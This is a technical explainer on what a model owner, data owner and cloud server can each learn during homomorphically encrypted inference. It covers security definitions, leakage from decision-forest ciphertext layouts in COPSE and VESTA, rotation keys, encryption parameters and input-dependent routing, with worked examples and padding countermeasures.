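# Information leakage in encrypted model inference: what the model owner, data owner and server each learn

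## The three roles and what encryption is meant to hide

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without being able to read it. One person encrypts some numbers and sends them to another, who adds and multiplies them without the secret key and sends back an encrypted result. When the first person decrypts that result, it matches what the same arithmetic would have given on the original numbers. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea in the 1970s, and in 2009 Craig Gentry found the first feasible scheme that supports both addition and multiplication. Such schemes are called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE).

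Much of a machine-learning model is addition and multiplication, so a model can run this way too. The user sends an encrypted input, and the model's operator processes it without reading it. The main obstacle has been slow computation, but it is getting faster. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran the language model BERT-Base on encrypted input in 8.8 seconds on graphics processors. The much larger Llama 3 8B took 43 seconds to process an encrypted prompt and produce the first word of its reply.

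Model inference can leak information even when the input is encrypted. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, warns that the phrase "the data are encrypted" suggests more protection than such systems provide. What leaks, and to whom, depends on who takes part and what each of them holds.

### Roles and the parties that play them

Suppose a hospital wants to classify patient records, and a diagnostics company has trained a suitable model that it regards as a trade secret. The company runs the model on a machine rented from a cloud provider. The company is the model owner, the hospital is the data owner, and the cloud provider's machine is the server. The hospital should get its classifications. The company should not see the records, the hospital should not see the model, and the cloud provider should see neither.

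Malik, Singhal and colleagues (2021) use the same three roles in *Vectorized Secure Evaluation of Decision Forests* to describe COPSE, their system for running decision forests under encryption. (A decision forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies an input by comparing its features with thresholds, for example by checking whether blood pressure is above 140.) They name the roles Maurice, Diane and Sally, for model, data and server, and call them abstract entities. A role is defined by what it holds and what it must do, so one party, meaning an actual organisation with its own interests, can play two roles.

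If the company in the example ran the model on its own machines, it would be both model owner and server. Most research assumes this arrangement, according to *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues. The data owner then deals with one server and is called the client. A hospital that had trained its own model and only wanted computing power would be both model owner and data owner. If the company shipped an encrypted model for the hospital to run on site, the hospital would be both data owner and server.

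The significance of a reported leak depends on whether the model owner also runs the server. If the server learns how deep the decision trees are, a company that runs its own server learns nothing new, because it built the trees, but a company that rents the server has revealed something about its product to an outsider.

### Computing on ciphertexts

In homomorphic encryption, the public key encrypts data and the secret key decrypts it. The server also needs evaluation keys for certain operations, chiefly multiplying and rotating ciphertexts. These keys let the server compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them. Jayashankar and colleagues put their size at 10 to 50 gigabytes for machine-learning workloads. In the standard two-party setup, which *EncFormer* (2026) follows, the client generates all the keys, keeps the secret key and sends the others to the server.

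In the schemes that matter here, a ciphertext is a pair (b, a), and one relation governs decryption:

b + a·s = message + noise

Here s is the secret key, a is random, and the noise is a small random error that the encrypting party adds on purpose. Sign conventions differ. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses b − a·s, while *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) puts the minus sign inside b, which gives the form above. In real schemes all of these are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but single numbers are enough to show the idea.

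In this example, all arithmetic wraps around at 1000, messages are digits from 0 to 9 scaled up by 100, and the secret key is s = 7. To encrypt the digit 4, the hospital draws a = 312 and noise 3, and computes b = 400 + 3 − 312·7 = −1781, which wraps to 219. The server sees only the pair (b, a) = (219, 312). The hospital, which knows s, computes 219 + 312·7 = 2403, wraps it to 403, rounds to 400 and divides by 100 to get 4.

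Encrypting a second digit, 3, with a = 845 and noise −2 gives b = 383. The server adds the two pairs and gets (602, 157). Decryption gives 602 + 157·7 = 1701, which wraps to 701, so the message is 7 and the noise is 1. The server has added 4 and 3 without seeing either. It can also multiply the first ciphertext by a number it knows. Doubling (219, 312) gives (438, 624), which decrypts to 806, so the message is 8 and the noise has gone from 3 to 6.

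The noise protects the key, s. Without it, anyone who knew the message inside a ciphertext would have an ordinary equation for s, and a few such equations would reveal the key. With noise, cryptographers believe that finding s is hard at realistic sizes, though a key as small as 7 would be easy to find.

But noise also limits the computation. In the toy scheme, once it reaches 50, rounding can give the wrong hundred, and the hospital may read the wrong digit. Adding ciphertexts increases noise slightly. Multiplying two ciphertexts increases it a lot, so designers track a computation's multiplicative depth, which is the length of the longest chain of multiplications in which each uses the result of the one before. They usually choose parameters large enough for that depth. The alternative is bootstrapping, a slow procedure in which the server reduces the noise in a ciphertext by running the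 decryption step under encryption.

CKKS, the scheme behind many encrypted neural networks, handles real numbers approximately and does not round away the noise, so a little of it remains in the last digits of the decrypted answer.

Encrypting one number at a time would be very wasteful, so a packed ciphertext holds a whole vector, with each value in its own slot. *SoK*, a survey of FHE software (Viand, Jattke and Hithnawi, 2021), gives the usual capacity as 2¹³ to 2¹⁶ values, or 8,192 to 65,536. An addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. A rotation shifts all the values by some number of slots, and those at the end wrap around.

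These three operations are enough for a weighted sum, the basic step of a neural network. Suppose that a patient record is (3, 1, 0, 2) and the company's weights are (2, 5, 1, 4):

- Multiplying slot by slot gives (6, 5, 0, 8).
- Rotating by two slots gives (0, 8, 6, 5), and adding that to the previous vector gives (6, 13, 6, 13).
- Rotating by one slot gives (13, 6, 13, 6), and adding again gives (19, 19, 19, 19).

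The score, 19, now sits in every slot, at a cost of one multiplication, two rotations and two additions.

A server cannot look inside a slot and act on what is there, so when it runs a decision tree, it cannot follow just one branch. It has to evaluate all of them and combine the results so that only the right label remains. Malik and colleagues point out that the running time therefore does not depend on the patient's data, so an eavesdropper cannot learn about the data by timing the computation. Functions such as ReLU and softmax, which neural networks apply between weighted sums, need polynomial approximations in CKKS. And since there is no indexing, programmers must fit each layer of a model into slots, by hand or with a compiler, in a way that depends closely on the layer's dimensions. This arrangement, called the layout, is one of the ways information about a model leaks.

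### What the encryption itself guarantees

Cryptographers define the security of an encryption scheme through a game, which *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (2022) sets out for FHE. A challenger generates keys and secretly flips a coin. The adversary picks any two messages and receives an encryption of the one the coin selects. It may repeat this as often as its computing power permits, and then it guesses how the coin landed. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half. This property is called IND-CPA security, and semantic security is a closely related formulation. Running the homomorphic operations gives the adversary no extra help, because anyone with the evaluation keys can run them.

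This is a strong promise for the hospital. Even if the cloud provider wrote down two possible records, one for a diabetic patient and one for a healthy patient, it couldn't tell which of them a ciphertext contains. But the promise covers only the contents of messages, and only against someone without the secret key.

Encryption does not necessarily hide how much data there is. Lindell's tutorial on security proofs, *How To Simulate It* (2017), defines semantic security by comparing an attacker who sees the ciphertext with one who does not, and both are given the length of the plaintext. With 8,192 slots per ciphertext, a hospital that packs its values tightly needs three ciphertexts for 20,000 values and one for 5,000, so the server can tell roughly how much data there is by counting ciphertexts. Encryption parameters are also sent unencrypted. *HE-MAN* (2023) describes a system whose parameters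 depend on the model, so the data owner can derive from them the maximum number of multiplications performed during inference.

Semantic security does not limit what the hospital can learn about the company's weights from the ciphertext it gets back. The semantic security game involves an adversary without the secret key, whereas the hospital has the key and receives a ciphertext that the weights helped to produce. Viand and colleagues note that FHE does not hide the computed function by default. Circuit privacy would hide it, and *SIMC 2.0* (2022) lists this property as "function privacy", separately from semantic security.

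Somebody has to decrypt the model's answer for it to be useful. Mann and colleagues observe that with enough queries, a client may work out a model's parameters or whether a given record was in its training data. They note that this risk comes with offering a model as a service, however well the cryptography works. *Gecko* (2026) likewise treats the class probabilities that a user receives as an intended disclosure, "not a breach". This is a reasonable limit on what encryption is expected to hide, but it leaves the model owner exposed to these attacks.

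### Leakage, measured against a trusted party

Where the encryption game is too narrow, cryptographers compare the real protocol with an imaginary one run by a perfectly trusted party. The company gives this party the model and the hospital gives it the record. The party computes the classification, gives it to the hospital, gives the others nothing, and forgets everything. Leakage is whatever a participant can work out in the real protocol that it could not have worked out in the imaginary one. Cryptographers use this comparison instead of a list of forbidden leaks because, as *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) points out, nobody can tell when such a list is complete.

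To make that exact, define a party's view as its own input, its own random choices and every message it receives. The protocol leaks nothing to that party if there is an efficient algorithm, a simulator, that takes only the party's input and output and produces a fake view that no efficient test can tell from the real one:

Simulator(own input, own output) ≈ real view

The reasoning is short. Anything the party can extract from the real view it could also extract from the fake one, and it could have made the fake one at home. (For functions that involve randomness, Lindell's definition compares the view together with everyone's outputs, since a fake view has to fit the answers that were actually given.)

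When the company runs its own server, the simulator must reproduce the company's view from the model alone, because the model is the company's input and the company receives no output. That view contains encrypted records. The simulator has no records, so it encrypts zeros instead. Security under the encryption game means the company cannot distinguish these ciphertexts from the real ones, which completes the argument for the company's side.

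Simulating what the hospital sees is harder. The simulator is given the record and the score, 19, so it makes a fresh encryption of 19. But the hospital holds the secret key, so it can see the noise in a ciphertext as well as the message. The simulator's ciphertext carries fresh noise, while the server's carries noise left over from the computation. Unless the server hides this difference, the two ciphertexts may look different, and then the simulation fails. The ordinary encryption guarantee is therefore enough to protect the hospital from the company, but protecting the company from the hospital takes more.

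Many useful protocols fail the strict definition because they reveal the number of layers in the network. Mann and colleagues describe interactive systems, in which client and server exchange messages after every layer. If the company's network has 12 layers, the hospital can count 12 exchanges. A simulator given only the record and the score cannot determine whether to produce 12 exchanges or 50, so the protocol cannot be proved secure under the strict definition.

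The remedy is to change the trusted party. It now gives the hospital the score and the number of layers, and the simulator gets both as well:

Simulator(own input, own output, number of layers) ≈ real view

With the number of layers declared as leakage, the proof can go through. That number still leaks, but the proof rules out anything further. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system for running models on long encrypted documents, uses this kind of definition. Its trusted party takes the client's input, the server's parameters and a public item μ, which includes the architecture, tensor shapes, sequence lengths, encryption parameters and execution schedule. Its theorem states that a semi-honest party learns nothing beyond its own output, μ, message sizes, timing that follows from the public schedule, and whether the run aborted.

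A theorem of this kind guarantees less when its list of permitted leaks is longer. *mmFHE* (2026), which applies FHE to radar measurements of vital signs, includes the neural network's weights in its explicit "leakage profile". *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) likewise treats the model's weights as public. This isn't a flaw in either system, since both are meant to protect only the client. But a company with a secret model could be badly misled by the phrase "leaks only public metadata and model parameters".

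Other work puts such matters out of scope. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude the input size, the number of generated tokens, the identity of the model and anything else that an observer could infer from the size or structure of the computation. This is honest but weaker than declaring the leakage, because a declaration comes with a proof that nothing else leaks, while an exclusion leaves open how much the excluded items reveal.

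### Semi-honest, malicious and colluding parties

All of this depends on how the parties behave. A semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, party follows the protocol exactly but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn from it. Most work on encrypted inference assumes semi-honest parties. Lindell calls this a very weak adversary model and notes that in some natural protocols a party can break security completely just by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way. He also defends the model because security under it rules out inadvertent leakage, which can be enough for parties who essentially trust each other and only want to be sure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere. This might well describe a hospital and a company with a contract between them, but not an anonymous customer of a public service.

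A malicious party may do anything. The server might return a ciphertext it didn't compute properly, or a client might submit something that is not a record. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) stresses that a cheating server can break confidentiality as well as spoil the answer. The server can craft ciphertexts that decrypt properly under some secret keys and not others, watch how the client reacts, and work towards recovering the key. Practical attacks of this kind exist for all the major schemes.

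A system can also mix the two assumptions. Mann and colleagues describe MUSE, which is designed for a semi-honest server and malicious clients, on the grounds that clients are more numerous, less regulated and less well protected than service providers.

Collusion means that two parties pool everything they hold and see. Semi-honest parties can collude because doing so doesn't require breaking the protocol, and the messages would not reveal it. The security definition extends to this case by giving the simulator the inputs and outputs of both colluding parties and requiring it to simulate their combined view. Collusion is only a concern when there is a third party left to protect. It can then be the most important risk, because one party may hold a ciphertext and another the key that decrypts it.

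### Three questions that fix an arrangement

Papers on encrypted inference differ in a great many details, but three questions settle most of what each party can see:

1. Who holds the secret key?
2. Who receives the answer?
3. Does the server hold the model encrypted or in the clear?

Encryption hides contents from everyone except the key holder, so the choice of key holder determines whom it protects. The client usually holds the key, but in *PrivDNN* (2026) the model owner does. The model owner encrypts part of a neural network and gives the whole network to the data owner, who runs it, but only the model owner can decrypt anything.

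The recipient of the answer usually also holds the key, and may learn more than the intended answer. Narasimhan describes a protocol for finding the most similar records across several sites. It is meant to return the few best matches, but it decrypts every candidate's score to rank them, so whoever receives the scores learns them all.

Inference runs faster when the model is not encrypted. Malik and colleagues found that their decision forests ran about 1.4 times as fast with plaintext models as with encrypted ones. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for encrypted neural networks, keeps the weights in plaintext on the server and mentions encrypting them as a possible extension that would protect the model too. When the company owns the server, it doesn't need to hide the weights from it, so it can leave them in plaintext without losing any secrecy.

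Leaving the model unencrypted is a serious risk to its owner when the server is a rented machine. Suppose the hospital holds the key and receives the answer. The cloud provider cannot read the patient records, but it can copy the company's entire model. The company can prevent this by encrypting the model, but in an ordinary scheme the server can only combine ciphertexts made under the same key pair, so the company has to use the hospital's. The hospital can then decrypt the model if the provider passes it the ciphertexts. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, by Chen, Dai and colleagues, studies one solution, multi-key encryption, which lets a server compute across ciphertexts made under different parties' keys.

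## What the layout of ciphertexts reveals about the model's shape

Even if the diagnostics company encrypts its model, the cloud provider must still store and run it, so the provider knows how many ciphertexts there are and what each one is for. These counts depend on the model's shape, meaning sizes such as the number of branches in a decision tree or the width of a neural network layer, but not the parameter values.

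This leakage is easiest to see in decision forests, because Malik and colleagues list what each party learns in COPSE. COPSE treats the features and possible labels as public. The model owner wants to hide the trees' shapes and thresholds.

### How COPSE evaluates a tree

Malik and colleagues explain their algorithm with a small tree that has two features, x and y, five branches and six leaves. With some made-up thresholds, it looks like this:

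| Branch | Test | If false | If true |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | y > 3 | go to d1 | go to d4 |
| d1 | x > 6 | go to d2 | go to d3 |
| d2 | y > 1 | leaf L0 | leaf L1 |
| d3 | x > 8 | leaf L2 | leaf L3 |
| d4 | y > 7 | leaf L4 | leaf L5 |

A record with x = 0 and y = 5 goes from d0 to d4 and ends at L4. The server can't follow that path, so it evaluates all five branches and then works out which leaf fits the results.

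It starts with the comparisons. The company puts all the thresholds in one vector, grouped by feature. Two branches test x and three test y, so the company pads the x group with a dummy value, called a sentinel, to make the groups equal. (COPSE uses 0.) The hospital copies each of its features three times to match:

- Thresholds: (6, 8, 0, 3, 1, 7)
- Record: (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5)
- Is the record's value larger? (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)

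COPSE splits the thresholds across ciphertexts by bit position. If thresholds have 8 bits, it uses eight ciphertexts. One holds the first bit of every threshold, another holds the second bit, and so on.

The results are now in the wrong order, and one of them is a meaningless comparison with the sentinel. To fix this, the server multiplies the vector by a reshuffling matrix, which has one row for each branch and one column for each entry of the padded vector:

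| | x | x | sentinel | y | y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the results for d0 to d4.

Next, the server processes the tree level by level, counting up from the leaves. Branches d2, d3 and d4 are at level 1, d1 at level 2 and d0 at level 3. For each level, a level matrix picks out the result of the branch above each leaf. Leaves L4 and L5 have no branch at level 2, so the matrix uses d4's result for them instead. A mask records which side of its branch each leaf is on, with 1 for the false side and 0 for the true side. The server then XORs the results with the mask, which gives 1 where the two bits differ, meaning that the leaf is still possible.

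| Level | Branch above L0 to L5 | Results | Mask | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d2 d2 d3 d3 d4 d4 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| 2 | d1 d1 d1 d1 d4 d4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 3 | d0 d0 d0 d0 d0 d0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |

Finally, the server multiplies the last column's three vectors slot by slot. Only L4 has a 1 at every level, so the product is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The server sends this to the hospital, which decrypts it.

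### What the server can count

The thresholds, matrices and masks are all ciphertexts, so the server never sees where the 1s are. It does learn how large these objects are, and four numbers describe their sizes:

- b is the number of branches, here 5.
- K is the maximum multiplicity, the largest number of branches that test the same feature. Three branches test y, so K = 3.
- q is the padded branch count, which is K times the number of features. Here it is 3 × 2 = 6, the length of the padded threshold vector.
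- d is the depth, or number of levels, here 3.

COPSE stores a matrix as diagonals, with one ciphertext for each. To multiply the matrix by a vector, the server multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the vector and adds up the products. This is efficient because it adds only 1 to the multiplicative depth, however large the matrix is. But the diagonals wrap around at the edges, so a matrix has as many diagonals as columns, and the server can find the number of columns by counting ciphertexts.

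| Part of the model | Ciphertexts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds with p bits | p | 8 |
| Reshuffling matrix | q | 6 |
| Level matrices | d × b | 15 |
| Level masks | d | 3 |
| Total | p + q + d(b + 1) | 32 |

The server must know which ciphertexts belong to which matrix to run the program, so it can read off q = 6, b = 5 and d = 3. The feature list is public, so it can also divide q by the number of features, 2, to get K = 3.

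A separate server learns b, q, d and K, according to the later analysis in Malik and colleagues' paper. These sizes follow directly from the way COPSE stores its matrices, so the paper's overview is wrong to state that the system reveals nothing about the model except K.

### How far the numbers narrow down the tree

Malik and colleagues do not estimate how useful these numbers would be for reconstructing the model. For a single tree, counting candidates gives some idea. The figures that follow are a new calculation, not a result from their paper.

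Suppose the cloud provider knows that the tree has five branches and two features. There are 42 binary trees with five branches, but only six have depth 3. The root is one branch, and the other four have to fit into two subtrees at most two levels deep. If one subtree has three branches and the other has one, there is one possible shape for each order, which gives two trees. If both subtrees have two branches, each has two possible shapes, which gives four trees.

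Each branch can test x or y, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign features to branches. In 20 of them, one feature appears three times and the other twice, as K = 3 requires. So the number of candidates falls from 42 × 32 = 1,344 to 6 × 20 = 120. If all candidates are equally likely, the provider gains about 3.5 bits of information. Most of the model is still secret, because the thresholds remain completely hidden and five 8-bit thresholds can hold up to 40 bits.

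But this result depends a lot on the tree. Four levels can hold at most 15 branches, so a tree with 15 branches and depth 4 must be full. The provider would then know exactly which of the 9,694,845 binary trees with 15 branches it had. The calculation also assumes that the provider already knows the number of branches, but the layout may be what reveals it. If a company retrained its model every month, the provider would then see the number of branches grow.

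Forests are harder to reconstruct. The server sees the total number of branches and the depth of the deepest tree, but it can't determine from these numbers how the branches are divided among the trees.

### What the data owner reads from the result

The hospital never handles the encrypted model, but it learns K because it must copy each feature K times. It learns more when it decrypts the answer, because COPSE returns a vector with a slot for every leaf rather than a single label.

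Malik and colleagues give the length of this vector as b + 1, which is correct for one tree because a binary tree always has one more leaf than branches. A forest of N trees has b + N leaves. The hospital can work out both b and N, because each tree puts exactly one 1 in the vector. If it decrypts 60 slots and finds five 1s, the forest has five trees and 55 branches.

To interpret the vector, the hospital also needs a codebook that gives the label for each slot. For the example tree, the codebook might read "healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, ill, healthy", so the 1 at L4 means "ill". From the codebook, the hospital can also see the order of the labels in the tree and that four of the six leaves are labeled "healthy". Malik and colleagues note that the number of leaves with a given label may hint at how likely the model is to predict it.

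In a decision forest, the hospital also sees each tree's vote. It might learn that three trees voted "ill" and two voted "healthy", when it only needed the final answer, "ill".

The hospital can find where one tree ends and the next begins by comparing results, although Malik and colleagues are right that the codebook alone doesn't show this. COPSE numbers the leaves tree by tree, so the first 1 in every result comes from the first tree and the second 1 from the second tree. If the first 1 has appeared as late as slot 9, and the second as early as slot 10, then the first tree has nine leaves. After enough varied queries, the hospital will know the size of every tree.

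Other protocols return less information. *Level Up* (Akhavan Mahdavi and Linkov, 2023) presents two that return a pair of numbers for every leaf. For the leaf that the record reached, the first number is 0 and the second is the label. For every other leaf, both numbers are random. The client can still count the leaves, but it sees only one label and needs no codebook.

### Padding and its costs

Malik and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce what COPSE reveals:

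| Change | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds more sentinels than it needs | The exact value of K, leaving an upper bound | A slightly larger reshuffling matrix |
| The server copies the features, instead of the data owner | All feature counts, from the data owner | Copying under encryption, which is much slower than copying plaintext |
| The server shuffles the result and the codebook | The order of the labels | One multiplication by a plaintext matrix |
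| The server adds extra labels to both | The number of leaves for each label | Very little, if combined with shuffling |
| The server adds up the votes | The vote of each tree | Expensive operations on ciphertexts and possibly extra rounds of messages |

The extra sentinels add little to the size of the encrypted model. If the company pretends that K is 5, q rises from 6 to 10, and the encrypted example tree grows from 32 ciphertexts to 36.

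The server should shuffle the slots into a new order for every query, because a fixed order would still let the hospital notice which slots never contain a 1 at the same time, and those slots probably belong to the same tree. If the server is a rented machine, the company itself should shuffle the codebook. Otherwise the provider would see how many leaves have each label.

Adding up the votes is the most demanding change because COPSE's slots hold single bits, in which 1 + 1 = 0. The server would have to switch to a different kind of arithmetic to count. Even then, the hospital could see from a total of three votes to two how close the decision was. To return only the winning label, the server would also have to compare the totals under encryption.

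None of these changes hides b or d from the server. Malik and colleagues don't suggest a way to hide them, but their layout allows it. The company could encrypt the matrix and mask of one level a second time and send both copies. Multiplying by the same bits twice changes nothing, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the server cannot tell that two ciphertexts hold the same values, so the tree would appear to have depth 4. This would require six more ciphertexts. The company could also add a fake branch, with an empty row in the reshuffling matrix and an empty column in every level matrix. In the example, that would add three ciphertexts, one for each level.

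A more thorough approach is to pad every tree until it is full. Akhavan Mahdavi and Linkov describe a protocol, PROBONITE, that does this and leaks only the depth. The example tree would go from five branches to seven. But full trees grow quickly with depth. In *Let's Stride Blindfolded in a Forest*, Ma, Tai and colleagues (2021) point out that some earlier protocols had to handle 2ᵈ real and dummy nodes even when the tree was sparse. At depth 20 that is over a million nodes, though the real tree might have only a few hundred. By contrast, Akhavan Mahdavi and Linkov say that in the XCMP protocol, a model owner who gives the tree to an outside server can encrypt the thresholds, but the server sees the whole structure.

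### VESTA

*VESTA* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up COPSE in two ways. It multiplies each level matrix by the reshuffling matrix before encryption, so the server does one less matrix multiplication. It can also split a large forest into sub-models and run them in parallel. Together these changes make inference about twice as fast and reduce memory use by 59.4 percent.

Zhao and colleagues are only partly right about what VESTA and COPSE leak. They say that VESTA leaks no more than COPSE, and that in both systems the matrix sizes inevitably reveal the number of branches, the number of leaves and the depth.

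A level matrix has one row per leaf, and the rows lie inside the ciphertexts. A ciphertext has thousands of slots however many the company uses, so the server can't find the number of leaves by counting ciphertexts. For a single tree, the server can still calculate it by adding 1 to the number of branches. For a forest, it would also need to know the number of trees. The server might also learn the number of leaves if its program has to extend a vector to exactly that length, but the program could fill all the slots instead. Malik and colleagues do not list the number of leaves among the things the server learns.

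VESTA can also hide the number of branches, b, better than Zhao and colleagues claim, because a merged matrix has q columns rather than b. In their example, the tree has five branches but the merged matrix has six columns, because they padded the threshold vector. If the matrices were stored as in COPSE, this tree would take 8 + 3 × (6 + 1) = 29 ciphertexts, and none of the counts would equal b.

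That advantage disappears in Zhao and colleagues' standard setting, which has no padding, so q = b. They chose this setting to measure performance rather than to provide more security. It requires the company to tell the hospital exactly how many times to copy each feature. For COPSE's example tree, the hospital would learn that two branches test x and three test y, which leaves 10 possible assignments of features to branches instead of 20.

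Splitting a forest into sub-models reveals more to the hospital. It has to prepare an input for each sub-model and decrypt a result from each, so it learns how many sub-models there are and how many branches and leaves each one has. For example, a forest might have two trees, one with five branches and one with two. If the company doesn't split it, the hospital sees nine leaves and two votes, so it knows there are seven branches in total, and 572 pairs of tree shapes are possible. If each tree is its own sub-model, the hospital knows both sizes after a single query, and only 84 pairs are possible.

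Zhao and colleagues argue that this doesn't compromise the model's privacy, which they define as hiding the contents of the nodes and the paths through the tree. Their argument is reasonable for sub-models with many large trees but less convincing for small ones, since a tree with two branches has only two possible shapes.

### Keys and parameters in neural networks

In encrypted neural networks, the model owner usually runs the server, so the client is the party that might learn something about the model's shape. The client doesn't see what happens on the server, but it has to use keys, an arrangement of input slots and encryption parameters that can all depend on the network.

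Rotation keys are a good example, because the server needs a separate key for every distance by which it rotates a ciphertext. *FEnc²* (Ran, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rotations in convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. A kernel combines each pixel with its neighbours, so a k × k kernel takes k² − 1 rotations, or 8 for a 3 × 3 kernel and 24 for a 5 × 5 kernel.

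The rotation distances are also informative. Suppose a simple layout stores an image row by row, with 32 pixels in each row. A pixel's neighbours are then 1, 31, 32 and 33 slots away in either direction. If the server requests keys for exactly these eight rotations, the client can guess that the network applies a 3 × 3 kernel to an image 32 pixels wide. Other layouts would give other distances, but a client that knows the packing method could reason the same way.

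Fully connected layers can leak their widths in the same way. *HADES* (2026) describes a system for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The system computes some of its rotation distances by dividing the number of slots by the width of a layer. With 32,768 slots, a rotation by 256 would mean a layer of width 128. This leak is unlikely to matter in federated learning, because the participants normally know the shape of the model they are training, but it would matter if a company used the same formula to serve a secret network.

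The company could instead ask every client for the same keys, for rotations by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 32,768 slots there are 15 of these, and the server can combine them to rotate by any distance. The keys would reveal nothing about the network. But a rotation by 21 slots would take three steps (16, 4 and 1) instead of one, and Ran and colleagues found that rotations take up about 70 percent of the running time for some large image networks. The company could also request extra keys as decoys, but these would enlarge key sets that already take up tens of gigabytes.

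The layout can also reveal information about the model's shape. In *FEnc²*, the server works out the best arrangement from the network's structure and sends the client a map showing which slot each input value goes in. Ran and colleagues regard the information used to make this map as public.

Encryption parameters mostly reveal the model's depth. In one version of *HE-MAN*, they include the maximum number of multiplications and the largest range of values in the model. If each layer uses one multiplication for its weights and three for its activation function, a limit of 20 multiplications suggests five layers. It could also mean ten layers with simpler activation functions, so the limit only hints at the depth. The company can obscure the depth by choosing parameters for a deeper network, but larger parameters make every operation slower. Bootstrapping also makes the limit less informative,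 because it lets the server keep multiplying past it.

In the other version of *HE-MAN*, the parameters include the range of input values that the model owner observed in a calibration dataset. If that dataset consists of real patient records, the parameters reveal something about those patients.

Encryption parameters reveal less about decision trees. COPSE's multiplicative depth is 2 log₂ p + log₂ d + 2, where p is the number of bits in each threshold and d is the depth of the tree. With 8-bit thresholds, this rounds up to 10 for a tree of depth 3 and is exactly 10 for a tree of depth 4. Malik and colleagues used a single set of parameters for all their test models. In Akhavan Mahdavi and Linkov's protocols, the multiplicative depth doesn't depend on the tree.

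### Treating the architecture as public

Many systems for encrypted neural networks do not try to hide the model's shape. *Falcon* (2023), a system for image networks, assumes that client and server both know the number of layers and the type, dimensions and bit width of each. *Cerium*, by Jayashankar and colleagues, also assumes that the architecture is public, so it leaves such metadata out of scope.

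Their measurements show that a large model's identity would be hard to hide from the machine that runs it. Before compression, encrypted inference takes 1.5 terabytes of memory for BERT-Base and 112 terabytes for Llama 3 8B. To make the two look alike, an operator would have to make BERT-Base use about 75 times as much memory.

A company that has trained a standard network on its own data arguably has little reason to hide the architecture, because the value is in the weights. *GALA* (2021), which describes a faster method for encrypted linear algebra, notes that many applications use well-known networks such as AlexNet or ResNet-50. The argument doesn't apply to a company that designed its own architecture. Knowing a model's shape may also make it easier to copy the model by querying it.

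For a company in that position, *GALA* suggests adding redundant layers and kernels, which requires extra computation. *PolyDNN* (2021), which divides inference among several cloud providers, proposes adding fake nodes at random places in the network. These receive inputs and compute outputs like real nodes, but the weights on their outgoing connections are zero, so they don't affect the answer. This works only if the providers can't read the weights, because anyone who could would see the zeros and be able to remove the fake nodes.

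### When the layout depends on the input

In all these examples, the layout depends on the model, so the number of ciphertexts reveals nothing about the values in a patient's record. This changes if the input determines which parts of the model run.

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) studies a mixture-of-experts model for DNA sequences. Each layer of such a model has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a short piece of the sequence) to only a few of them. The client runs the router itself and sends encrypted tokens to the servers that host the experts. The weights are public, so only the sequence is secret.

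The servers can't read the tokens, but the system needs the number that go to each expert. With 24 layers and 8 experts in each, there are 192 counts for every sequence. Yang and Liu trained a simple classifier to guess from these counts which of 16 organisms a sequence came from. It was right 54.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent for random guessing. The counts were quite coarse because the client sent its tokens in blocks of 256.

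When the client padded every expert's share to match the busiest expert in the same layer, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8.9 percent, but the client had to send 1.38 times as many slots. Padding that didn't depend on the input removed the leak completely but required the client to send 2.71 times as many.

Yang and Liu also tried padding to the busiest expert with smaller blocks of 16 tokens. This took slightly fewer slots than the unpadded version with large blocks, and the classifier's accuracy was 25.0 percent. They present this as an improvement in both bandwidth and privacy, which is true compared with no padding. But the classifier was still right four times as often as chance, so this padding would be a poor choice for human DNA.

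COPSE avoids this kind of leak by evaluating every branch for every record. The *CipherGenome* results suggest that a system leaks information when it skips the parts of a model that an input doesn't need.

### Timing and traffic

Akhavan Mahdavi and Linkov's measurements illustrate how running time can reveal a model's shape, even though it doesn't depend on the patient's data. Message size in their protocols doesn't depend on the size of the tree, so an eavesdropper who only measures traffic learns nothing about the tree's size. But in one of the protocols, the running time rises in proportion to the number of branches. A client that knew the server's speed could estimate that number by timing the replies.

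It would learn much less about how the branches are arranged. The step that depends on the tree's structure takes at most 10 percent of the running time, so balanced and unbalanced trees of the same size take about the same time. In the other protocol, which packs many comparisons into each ciphertext, the running time rises only when the tree needs another ciphertext. A server could also hide the differences by waiting until a fixed time to reply.

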